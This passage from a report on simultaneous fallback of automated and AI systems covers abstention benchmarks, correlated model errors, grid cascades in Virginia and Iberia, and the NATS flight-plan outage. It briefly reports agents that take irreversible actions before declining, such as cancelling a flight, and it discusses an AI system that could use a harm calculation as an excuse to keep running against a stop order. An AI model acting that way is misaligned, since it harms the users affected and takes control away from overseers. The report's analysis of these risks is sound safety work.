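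Two selection rules can also react very differently to the same change. Rubi and Katz tested two rules on the fifth of each dataset where errors were likely to be worst, using the thresholds that had accepted 70% of all cases. The abstention rate of a learned selector rose by a median of 19 percentage points, compared with only 5 points for a simpler rule that rejects a case when the predicted range of answers is wide. On three datasets, the learned selector rejected between 73% and 96% of the difficult cases. On two others, both rules rejected fewer cases than usual. The test used unusual parts of existing data, so it cannot show how the rules would behave in a real emergency.

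A theoretical guarantee may even call for mass abstention. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes PQ learning, a framework in which a model learns from labeled examples of familiar data and unlabeled examples of new data. The model should make few errors on the new data and reject little of the familiar data, however the two are related. This goal doesn't limit how much of the new data the model rejects, and a related framework lets it reject the new data altogether. If the new data come from a disaster, a fleet could satisfy the guarantee while providing no service.

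### Language models

Tests of language models mostly find that they abstain too rarely. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as a request for a dog's dose of medicine that leaves out the dog's weight. It measured how often each of 20 models abstained when it should have. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the models sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

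*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 more recent models as agents that could use tools. Each of the 263 tasks came in two versions, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline because of a single change, such as a broken tool. The best model handled both versions correctly for 59.5% of the tasks. Some agents declined only after taking an irreversible action. For example, an agent might cancel a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradict each other.

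Models also differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, always with an option to abstain. When the right answer was on the list, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, two models from the same company. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. In this test, abstention depended far more on the model than on whether the right answer was listed, though replacing one answer is a much subtler change than an emergency such as an earthquake would cause.

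Policy refusals vary just as much. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9% across models given identical prompts about biological research. The most common reason for refusing was safety policy, which a vendor can change for all its customers at once.

The danger for a fleet is that many systems run the same model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify an author's age group and found that stated confidence was a much better guide to which model was answering than to whether the answer was right. DeepSeek V4 reported an average confidence of 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5.2. If a thousand copies of such a model abstained below a confidence of 80, most would answer nearly every question, but raising the limit to 90 would probably make most of them abstain.

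### What systems share

A common-cause failure needs a way for one cause to reach many components. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, who adapted the beta-factor model to software in control systems, therefore look for both a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism". For example, a blackout is a shared cause, and identical rules for dark junctions couple the cars to it. AI systems can be coupled in several ways:

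| What the systems share | Possible trigger | Systems that may stop |
|---|---|---|
| A model or software version | Inputs that the model handles poorly, or a faulty update | Every copy that meets those inputs or installs the update |
| A vendor's policy | Stricter rules on what the model may answer | All customers, even in unrelated services |
| A map or other reference data | An earthquake that changes the roads | Every vehicle in the affected area |
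| A cloud service or network | An outage | Every system that cannot work offline |
| A threshold rule | A disturbance that crosses the same limit everywhere | Products from different makers that follow the rule |
| Remote staff | More requests than the staff can answer | Every system that waits for an answer |

Data centers with different owners can leave the power grid together, for the reason given in the threshold row. Identical software has stopped many trains at once. Several couplings can act on the same fleet. In San Francisco, the cars shared both a rule for requesting confirmation and the staff who answered the requests, so $q$ rose as the queue grew.

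*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that many AI agents will probably run on a few similar models and so share failure modes. Systems from different vendors may still fail together if the vendors rent the same infrastructure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the few cloud and model providers behind critical functions as a potential single point of failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) extends the concern to medicine, using the example of a fleet of triage assistants that run on one clinical model.

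Economists study a related problem, algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions even when no sudden shock occurs and the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker alone. For example, if all employers rank applicants with one algorithm, they all overlook the same good candidate.

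Later work disputes how serious this is. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can match or beat a variety of separate ones if it combines several algorithms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on welfare loss in one type of hiring market and finds no grave risk there. Neither result makes simultaneous fallback less of a concern, since a shared system can be very accurate on average and still stop everywhere at once. Combining algorithms could make the shared system abstain less often, but every user would still depend on the same combination.

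### Correlated errors and correlated abstention

Using different models helps less than one might expect, at least against errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one time in three for random choices. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

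Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, because some applicants are less suitable for the job.

The pattern persists in newer models. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic diagnose students' mistakes in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how strongly their decisions correlated after accounting for the gap between price and true value. The correlation rose with the models' general ability,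 and sharing a provider made no significant difference. They estimate that averaging over even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of a single model's variance.

No published study appears to have measured how often separately deployed AI systems abstain at the same moment in response to the same event. The nearest evidence is in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024), which tested ways of making language models refuse to discuss chosen concepts. It applied the same technique, showing the model a few examples, to two models from different companies, and their refusal rates for individual concepts had a correlation of 0.81. Correlations between different techniques were weak. This suggests that a shared abstention method may make different models refuse in similar cases, but the study induced the refusals deliberately and did not test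 how the models react to an emergency.

Correlated error is not a good substitute for the missing measurement. Two models that confidently make the same mistake will both answer, so their errors may be highly correlated even though neither abstains. Researchers could fill part of the gap with existing data from Wilcox and colleagues, who asked eight models the same questions three times each. They should be able to count how often two models abstained on the same question and check whether this happened more often than it would if the models abstained independently.

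### When too few systems stop

The threshold example assumed that unfamiliar inputs raise the risk score. If they don't, $q$ stays low and the fleet keeps running while many systems make the same mistakes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested this on artificial data and on images for detecting cancer, some of which came from a different hospital system. The more the inputs changed, the worse the models became at telling easy cases from hard ones, and they gave wrong answers with too much confidence.

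Saeed and colleagues found an extreme case when their smaller model sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories, a task outside its training. On this and one other unfamiliar task, between 30% and 60% of answers were wrong even among the 5% with the highest confidence. A stricter threshold would not have fixed this unless it rejected almost every answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) similarly warns that a confidence threshold can control how often a model answers but still not respond properly when evidence is lost. This could happen in a car whose camera is obscured by smoke.

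Overconfidence generally makes it more likely that too few systems will stop. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. An operator who sets a threshold of 85% stated confidence, expecting at least 85% accuracy, might get many more wrong answers than planned.

A crisis could therefore produce 600 stops or almost none, depending on the score as well as the crisis, and a model's record on ordinary days is not enough to predict which. Replaying recordings from past emergencies would give a better estimate of $q$, although the next emergency may look different.

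### When people switch the system off

People can also withdraw a system that has not abstained. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, scores a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. The University of Michigan's hospital used a threshold of 6 out of 100, and many others used 5 or 6, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

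*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case, using an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The rise was fairly consistent at larger hospitals and more mixed at smaller ones.

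Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported getting too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls the alerts spurious and says that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. But Wong and colleagues, who did not measure the model's accuracy, point out that hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and could have triggered more alerts even if the model worked perfectly.

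These hospitals were coupled because they used the same model with similar thresholds, but each decided for itself whether to keep the alerts. If many had reached Michigan's conclusion in the same week, they would have fallen back simultaneously, and no calculation from the model's scores could have predicted it. The consequences would also have differed from those of a robotaxi stop, because turning off the alerts reduced the nurses' workload and staff could still look for sepsis themselves. Patients were worse off only if the alerts had been catching cases that staff would otherwise have missed.

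## How one fallback sets off others

An event can stop many systems directly, or it can stop a few whose fallback then stops others. The second case can happen in three ways. Systems that withdraw can change conditions for those still running, overload a backup by all switching to it, or deprive another service of something it needs.

The estimate $n \times e \times q$ treats $q$, the probability that an exposed system stops, as fixed. With feedback, $q$ rises as more systems stop. Suppose each stop causes $r$ further stops on average. If the event itself stops $s$ systems, the total is $s + sr + sr^2 + \dots$, which equals $s/(1-r)$ when $r$ is below 1. With $r = 0.5$, 100 stops become 200, and with $r = 0.9$ they become 1,000. If $r$ is 1 or more, the stops keep spreading until something else halts them or every system has stopped.

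### Data centers leaving the grid in Virginia

Data centers use uninterruptible power supplies to protect their computers from dips in the grid's voltage. These switch to a battery or a flywheel almost instantly and can keep the computers running until diesel generators start. After a short dip, battery systems normally return to grid power automatically, while flywheel systems usually stay off it until someone switches them back.

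Some data centers also have a control that counts voltage dips. The typical setting is three dips within one minute, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids. At the third dip, the data center moves to its backup supply and stays there until staff reconnect it by hand. This is a lock-out, a protective stop that a system cannot leave without a reset.

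On the evening of July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Equipment at each end of the line disconnected it and then tried several times to reconnect it, which is standard practice because many faults clear within moments. Because this short circuit was permanent, the attempts to reconnect led to a total of six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the line's protection cleared every one correctly. But each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

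The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centers whose own equipment had disconnected them. NERC attributes most of the loss to the combination of repeated reconnection attempts and dip counters. The fault itself was routine, and both mechanisms worked as intended.

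The large customers that disconnected from the grid in 2024 mostly responded to a shared trigger and did not cause one another to disconnect. But when large customers disconnect, less power flows through the lines and the voltage rises. The frequency rises too, because generators are producing more than customers are using. In 2024 the voltage reached 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks, which raise voltage.

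Two years later, this side effect apparently caused more data centers to leave the grid. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a wire pulled out of its fitting on another Virginia line. Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) is accompanied by a preliminary timeline from Dominion, the local utility. It shows that 2,970 MW of demand left first and another 1,099 MW followed 67 seconds later. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, attributes the second wave to the high voltage that the first caused.

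If that is the whole explanation, $r$ was about 0.37. But the last attempts to reconnect the damaged line came 15 and 10 seconds before the second wave, so some data centers may have reacted to new voltage dips, as in 2024. The same ratio would also have produced a third wave of about 400 MW, but the timeline shows none. When the voltage rose too high, automatic equipment disconnected capacitor banks, which was also a protective response but reduced the disturbance. Operators took further steps to lower the voltage.

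The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but the usual figure for the event is about 3,800 MW. The lower figure is the net drop in total demand. PJM's demand fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, and demand in Dominion's area fell by 3,869 MW. Neither PJM nor Dominion explains the remaining 200 to 290 MW. Some of the first data centers may have returned before the second wave left, or other customers may have started using more power. PJM's and Dominion's clocks also don't match, since PJM recorded its lowest demand almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave.

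The grid held both times, so these events were warnings. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, against a normal 60 Hz, and settled in about four minutes. In 2026 it peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, within the 30 allowed. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that the disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago. Henry adds in *Large Load Risk* that conditions took longer than usual to return to normal. The growing size of the events is more worrying than either outcome. Data centers in the area also dropped about 1,500 MW in February 2025, and the 2026 event was two and a half times as large.

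The fallback worked for the data centers, whose computers kept running. Under Stolte and colleagues' taxonomy, a data center that provides full service on its own generators is fail-operational. Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs such power systems, argues in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Designers chose cautious settings when the industry was too small to affect the grid, and companies then copied the designs from site to site. Waymo's rule for dark junctions has a similar history.

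Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, takes a stricter position and says that data centers should not disconnect at all over a fault that clears normally. They would have to stay connected during a short disturbance, which is called ride-through. NERC and PJM sent the federal regulator proposals for new requirements in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

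### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, a similar feedback loop, this time among generators, contributed to a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal. Many generators had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. When generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, the grid lost that absorption and the voltage rose further. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls this the first blackout of its kind.

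The voltage was already rising before the large disconnections. Earlier that half hour, the flow of power had swung across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Shortly after 12:32 p.m., large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. These plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when the grid needed them to absorb more.

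Then 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW followed near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces within the next two seconds. The blackout was complete by 12:33:29. Each loss was larger than the one before, whereas the second wave in Virginia was about a third the size of the first. The comparison is rough, because other changes were also raising the voltage in Spain.

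The automatic defenses in Spain and Portugal, which disconnect customers when the frequency falls, worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation, but the events in Virginia suggest that it may also have raised the voltage further.

Some generators disconnected too early. At least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation. Some generators had limits set too low, some disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass, and others measured the voltage at the wrong place.

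But a generator that disconnected correctly could also make matters worse. Spanish rules allowed operators to run the main network at up to 435 kV in some conditions, and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Correcting every faulty setting would have prevented the premature disconnections, but generators could still have followed the rules and disconnected at almost the same voltage that operators were allowed to reach.

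The expert panel also found causes unrelated to disconnection settings. Several conventional power stations often failed to absorb as much reactive power as they should have. Staff had to switch on shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand. Only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to add the rest. Small solar installations, including rooftop panels, also disconnected, and grid operators could not see or control most of them.

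The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of voltage control could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects the popular explanations that too little inertia or too much renewable energy caused the blackout.

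How many further stops one stop causes therefore depends on the conditions around the systems as well as on the systems themselves. Virginia's grid had enough spare control capacity to absorb the disconnections. In Spain, the same generator settings might have done little harm on a day when the voltage had more room to rise.

### When every system uses the same backup

A fallback can also do harm by adding load elsewhere. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes an outage of Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. The site had begun to show shipping speeds for every product, which it got from a supply chain database that could not keep up with the site's traffic. Each web server therefore kept a local store of recent answers, called a cache. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly.

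This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every server turned to the database. The database locked up, the servers waited for it, and the whole site went down. Amazon's warehouses around the world used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, the site would only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

The fallback could look safe because the database can handle the extra load when only a few caches fail. Suppose a site receives 2,000 requests a second, its caches answer 90% of them, and the database can handle 300. The database normally receives 200 requests a second. If a share $f$ of the caches fails, it receives $200 + 1{,}800f$. With 5% of caches down, it receives 290 and can still keep up. With 6% down, it is overloaded, and with all of them down, it receives nearly seven times what it can handle. A test that switched off one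 server's cache would have passed. Gabrielson makes the same point about the real outage, which required failures on many machines at once.

Waymo's remote staff were a shared backup of this kind during the San Francisco blackout.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

An overload usually ends when its cause does. In what engineers call a metastable failure, the system's reaction to the overload creates enough extra work to keep the system overloaded after the cause is gone.

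Repeated requests are the most common reason one fallback sets off others. Suppose a service can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 250. Senders wait a few seconds for an answer, then retry up to three times. A brief fault lets a long queue build up. Once answers take longer than senders will wait, the service spends all its time on requests that senders have already given up on. Each new request is now sent four times, so 1,000 arrive every second, and the queue keeps growing after the fault ends. The queue can shrink only if new requests fall below 75 a second.

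In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. At least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures studied. Many lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load, for example by rejecting some requests.

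The extra work can come from inside the system. Huang and colleagues also describe a failure at Twitter in which garbage collection, the routine clearing of unused memory, took up capacity that the overloaded servers needed for requests.

Companies mostly publish reports on their worst incidents, so the study cannot show how common metastable failures are among outages in general. Some reports lacked detail, and the researchers marked those cases as only plausible. The study's main warning is that operators knowingly run systems close to the point where a disturbance could cause a metastable failure, because keeping enough spare capacity to be safe is expensive. For example, a cache saves money by letting a small database serve a large site, but the database cannot handle the full load if the cache fails.

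People also repeat requests. If many stranded passengers in Wuhan called as often as the one who needed more than 20 attempts, most of the calls to Baidu that evening were repeat calls.

### From power to signals to emergency calls

Some services stop because another service they depend on has stopped. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) reported that trains, traffic lights, cash machines, phones and internet access all failed in the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Some of these failures then slowed efforts to restore power, because local grid companies and power stations lost voice communications, according to POWER.

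In San Francisco, such a chain affected the emergency services. The power cut knocked out traffic signals, and robotaxis waiting for remote staff delayed transit vehicles, an ambulance and a fire unit. The robotaxis also took up dispatchers' time on a day with far more emergency calls than usual.

One Waymo car was also in the way of firefighters at the burning substation, where the chain had started. The utility later cut more power for the firefighters' safety. This probably darkened more traffic signals about an hour before the surge in requests to Waymo's staff, but no one has shown that it caused the surge.

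This chain combined all three routes. The signals stopped because they lost power. The cars could still drive, but their requests overloaded a shared backup. The ambulance and the fire unit worked normally until stopped cars changed road conditions. An analyst who only listed which services need electricity would have identified the risk to the signals but not to the ambulance.

Backup equipment can break one of these links and create another. Virginia's data centers have generators so that a power cut does not stop their computers, but those generators also made it easy for them to leave the grid all at once.

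### Which feedbacks AI services could share

Robotaxis provide direct evidence that an AI service can overload a shared backup. For other AI services, the risk is inferred, but the inference is fairly safe where people handle the cases that a system declines. Suppose a clinic's triage program receives 1,000 cases an hour and passes 5% of them to nurses, who can handle 60 an hour. If an emergency raises that share to 10%, the nurses receive 100 cases an hour, and after three hours 120 patients are waiting.

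If coverage then returns to normal, the nurses can handle only 10 extra cases an hour, so clearing the backlog takes 12 hours. The backlog may never clear if patients call again while they wait. If each waiting patient called back once every ten hours on average, and each call took as long as a new case, the calls would add 12 cases an hour. The backlog would then grow even though the program was working normally, as happens with servers in a metastable failure.

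Software backups could fail in the same way. Suppose one company's model handles 60% of a region's requests, and a rival's model handles the other 40% but can handle at most 50%. If the first model goes down and every customer switches automatically, the rival receives twice the load it can handle. AI agents that automatically repeat failed requests would increase the load further. No AI outage described in this report happened in exactly this way, but Huang and colleagues found the same mechanism in the kind of cloud services that AI products run on.

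Like other online services, AI services also depend on power, networks and data centers. Loss of a server connection is one possible explanation for the stops in Wuhan. AI agents that rely on one another could create new dependencies. For example, an agent that plans ambulance routes might abstain because a traffic-forecasting agent has declined to give a forecast. This is also an inference. A planner that can work from older traffic data would avoid the problem.

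The feedback seen in Virginia and Spain requires systems to share an environment that each can change. Copies of a language model that answer separate users mostly don't share one, so one copy's refusal has little effect on the next copy's input. Trading agents share a market, so if some withdrew when prices became erratic, the rest would have fewer trading partners, prices could jump further, and more agents might reach their limits. This resembles the Iberian cascade, but the resemblance does not show how large $r$ would be.

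There are signs that one robotaxi's stop can cause another's. Waymo listed stationary vehicles ahead among the causes of stops during the blackout, and photographs showed its cars blocking one another. The company could estimate $r$ from its own records by checking how often the stationary vehicle ahead was another Waymo car.

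## Deciding whether to stop, degrade or carry on

A system that is unsure whether to continue can do harm either way. It should stop when

$$p \times A > S(n),$$

where $p$ is the probability that continuing causes an accident, $A$ is the harm from an accident, and $S(n)$ is the harm that one more stop adds when $n$ other systems have already stopped. Put another way, the system should stop when $p$ is above the threshold $S(n)/A$.

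Suppose an accident does 1,000 units of harm and a single stopped car does 1. A car should then stop if its risk of an accident while driving is above 0.1%. At a risk of 0.5%, its expected accident harm is 5 units, so it should stop. Now suppose hundreds of cars have stopped, few lanes are open, and each further stop does 20 units of harm. The threshold rises to 2%, so the same car should keep driving. But if the crisis that stopped the other cars also raises this car's risk to 5%, its expected accident harm is 50 units and it should stop. A dark traffic signal may be like the 0.5% case, and live wires across a street like the 5% case.

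If $H(n)$ is the total harm from $n$ stops, the harm from the next stop is $S(n) = H(n+1) - H(n)$. This can differ a lot from the average harm per stop. For example, once two stopped cars have closed a two-lane street, a third that stops behind them may add almost no harm. The harm from another stop can therefore depend more on where the car stops than on how many others have stopped.

An accident can also do more harm in an emergency, because ambulances take longer to arrive and a crashed car blocks the road too. If $A$ doubled to 2,000, the threshold in the crowd would fall from 2% to 1%.

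### How many should stop

The rule works badly when identical cars apply it at the same moment. If no car has stopped, every car with a 0.5% risk should stop, but if they all do, most of them would have done less harm by continuing.

Suppose 600 cars face this choice, and the harm from one more stop rises steadily from 1 for the first car to 20 for the last. It reaches 5, the expected accident harm from continuing, at about the 126th car. The least harmful outcome is for about 126 cars to stop and the rest to drive on:

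| What the 600 cars do | Harm from stops | Expected accident harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stop | 6,300 | 0 | 6,300 |
| All continue | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 126 stop and 474 continue | About 380 | 2,370 | About 2,750 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from avoiding the mass stop, and finding the ideal number of cars to stop prevents only a little more harm. Which cars stop would matter more in a real fleet, where some face a higher risk than others and some are next to an empty parking space. Individual cars cannot make that choice well alone, which is one reason for fleet-wide limits on stopping. If the risk were 5%, however, driving on would cause 30,000 units of expected harm, and all 600 cars should stop.

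A car that has lost its connection may not know how many others have stopped, but the lost connection is some evidence that many have. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, crises were rare, but about 60% of all stops happened during them. If a stop does 20 units of harm in a crisis and 1 otherwise, the average stop does about 12. The threshold for a car with no other information should therefore be about 1.2%, which is 12 times what a designer would choose after studying one car on an ordinary day.

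### A slower service instead of none

Many systems can degrade, and this is often better than stopping or carrying on as normal. Suppose a car with a 0.5% risk of collision slows to walking pace and heads for a side street. This cuts its risk to 0.2% and the harm from any collision to 100 units, so its expected accident harm is 0.2 units. If the slow car adds 0.5 units of harm through delay, the total is 0.7, which is less than the harm from stopping even when no other car has stopped.

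In the crisis, suppose driving slowly carries a 2% risk and causes 3 units of delay. The total is 5, compared with 20 for stopping and 50 for driving normally. These numbers are invented, and a slow car on a motorway could be more dangerous than a fast one. But a designer who compares only stopping and driving normally may miss an option that is better than both.

An automated car can also put off the decision. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that prepare for several possible futures at once. For example, if another driver might turn across its path, the car holds a course and speed that let it either stop or proceed until it can tell what the driver is doing, perhaps with 95% confidence. This could prevent unnecessary stops where waiting a few seconds brings new information. It would help less at a dark traffic signal, which will probably still be dark when the car gets there.

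### The case for fail-safe design

A system has to estimate its own risk to apply the decision rule, and an undetected fault may corrupt that estimate. Suppose a car in the crowd calculates a risk of 0.5% but may have a hidden fault that makes the true risk 10%. If the chance of such a fault is more than about one in six, the average risk is above 2% and the car should stop. Models are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, so a one-in-six chance may be plausible in a disaster. A simple fail-safe rule requires only a sign that something is wrong, which is easier to get than an accurate probability.

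Systems that continue can also share an error. If 600 cars each have an independent 0.5% risk of crashing, about three will crash, and seldom more than seven. If they share software that misjudges a certain hazard, the average could still be three, but with no crashes in 19 emergencies and 60 in the twentieth. A city's ambulances might cope with three crashes but not 60. An analyst should therefore let $A$ rise with the number of simultaneous accidents, just as $S$ rises with the number of simultaneous stops, because otherwise continuing will look safer than it is.

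Fail-safe designs are also simpler to verify than fail-operational ones, which must keep working after a failure. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard verifying a fail-operational design can be. Schmid and colleagues examined the logic by which a BMW driving system switches to its backup. The system had too many possible states for engineers to work through every failure in the usual way, so they used model checking, in which a program searches a mathematical model of the system for states that violate the safety requirements. The search found failures that other methods would have missed. To keep it manageable, they had to limit the combinations of failures and the depth of the search. They also checked only the switching logic, not how the car drives after the switch.

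Letting an AI system keep running whenever it calculates that stopping would do more harm could weaken human control. An attacker could keep the system running by corrupting the calculation, and a system with goals its developers did not intend could use the calculation as an excuse to continue. The decision rule should therefore apply only to stops that a system initiates because of its own uncertainty. When an authorized person orders a stop, the system should obey regardless of how much harm it estimates stopping would do.

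The person giving the order still has to weigh its drawbacks, and a choice of commands would help. An operator who suspects an attack might halt every car at once, while one worried about a storm could have the cars finish crossing any junction they are in and then park.

### The case for fail-operational design

Some systems have no safe state mid-task. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car in the fast lane may have nobody ready to take the wheel. Schmid and colleagues consider fail-operational behavior necessary when switching a system off does not immediately lead to a safe state. It may also be necessary when other people depend on the service, even if the system could shut down without harm to itself. For example, the data centers in Virginia protected their own computers by disconnecting from the grid, but put everyone else's supply at risk.

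The BMW system has two channels, each with its own sensors, control software, steering and brakes. Only the main channel controls the engine, because a car that loses engine power can still steer and slow down. If the main channel fails, the switching logic has 200 milliseconds to activate the backup. The car then slows down and asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond in time, the car makes an emergency maneuver such as braking. Stolte and colleagues would probably call this system fail-degraded.

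The backup is allowed to run only for a limited time, because it meets a lower safety standard than the main channel and a second failure would leave the car with no backup. This limit is reasonable for one car, but if one event switches a whole fleet to backup with a ten-minute limit, the backup only delays the mass stop by ten minutes, unless the cars use that time to park out of the way.

A backup also has to survive whatever disabled the main system. Schmid and colleagues assume that no single cause will disable both channels, but designers have to ensure this. Vyas and Xu recommend combining different kinds of sensor, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and using different algorithms for the same task. They also warn that redundancy costs money, makes a system more complex, and adds parts that can fail.

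### An identical backup: British air traffic control

On August 28, 2023, a single flight plan disabled both the main and backup systems that process flight plans for NATS, Britain's main provider of air traffic control. An independent panel reconstructed the failure in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority, the country's aviation regulator.

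At 8:32 a.m., the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software looked for the point at which the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan included DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. The main system disconnected itself to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers.

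The backup took over, received the same plan, hit the same error and disconnected too. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. In the beta-factor model, $\beta$ was 1 for this kind of fault. If a tenth of the main system's failures came from such software errors, an identical backup could prevent at most nine outages in ten.

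Staff began entering plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. Controllers still had four hours of stored data, but it became less accurate as flights changed speed or route, so NATS had departures reduced. The panel found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure, but it disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people and cost about £75 million to £100 million.

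NATS argued that shutting down was the safest option. The software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many were, so continuing might have sent more bad data to controllers. It also could not hand the plan to staff, because the error stopped it from completing the checks needed to remove the plan from the queue. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, added that the system must never lose a plan, because later messages may amend it.

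The panel disagreed and concluded that the system should have been able to set the plan aside and continue. Later evidence supports that conclusion. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the original 2018 software would have sent this plan to staff and kept processing the others. The supplier had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the software in 2021.

This does not fully address NATS's concern about many bad plans arriving together, but a limit on failures could. For example, the system might set aside the first bad plan and shut down only if five of the next hundred also fail. It had already processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination of conditions, so one strange plan was weak evidence that the rest were corrupt.

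More testing might not have caught the problem. BTW Media reports that more than 400,000 test plans did not reproduce the combination that caused it. Designers can't foresee every strange input, so they need a way to contain the ones they miss.

The shutdown lasted much longer than the diagnosis required. Whenever engineers reconnected the system, a message queue sent it the same plan and it shut down again. NATS did not contact the supplier until more than four hours after the failure began. The supplier estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

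Better backups would have been expensive. NATS calculated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to process 80% of the normal volume by hand. Even if the extra staff could prevent all the harm from such an outage, they would pay for themselves only if outages like it happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected more errors from so much manual work, and the panel agreed that the expense was not justified. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but not for flight plans, citing the cost. Setting aside the one bad flight plan would have cost far less than extra staff or different backup software.

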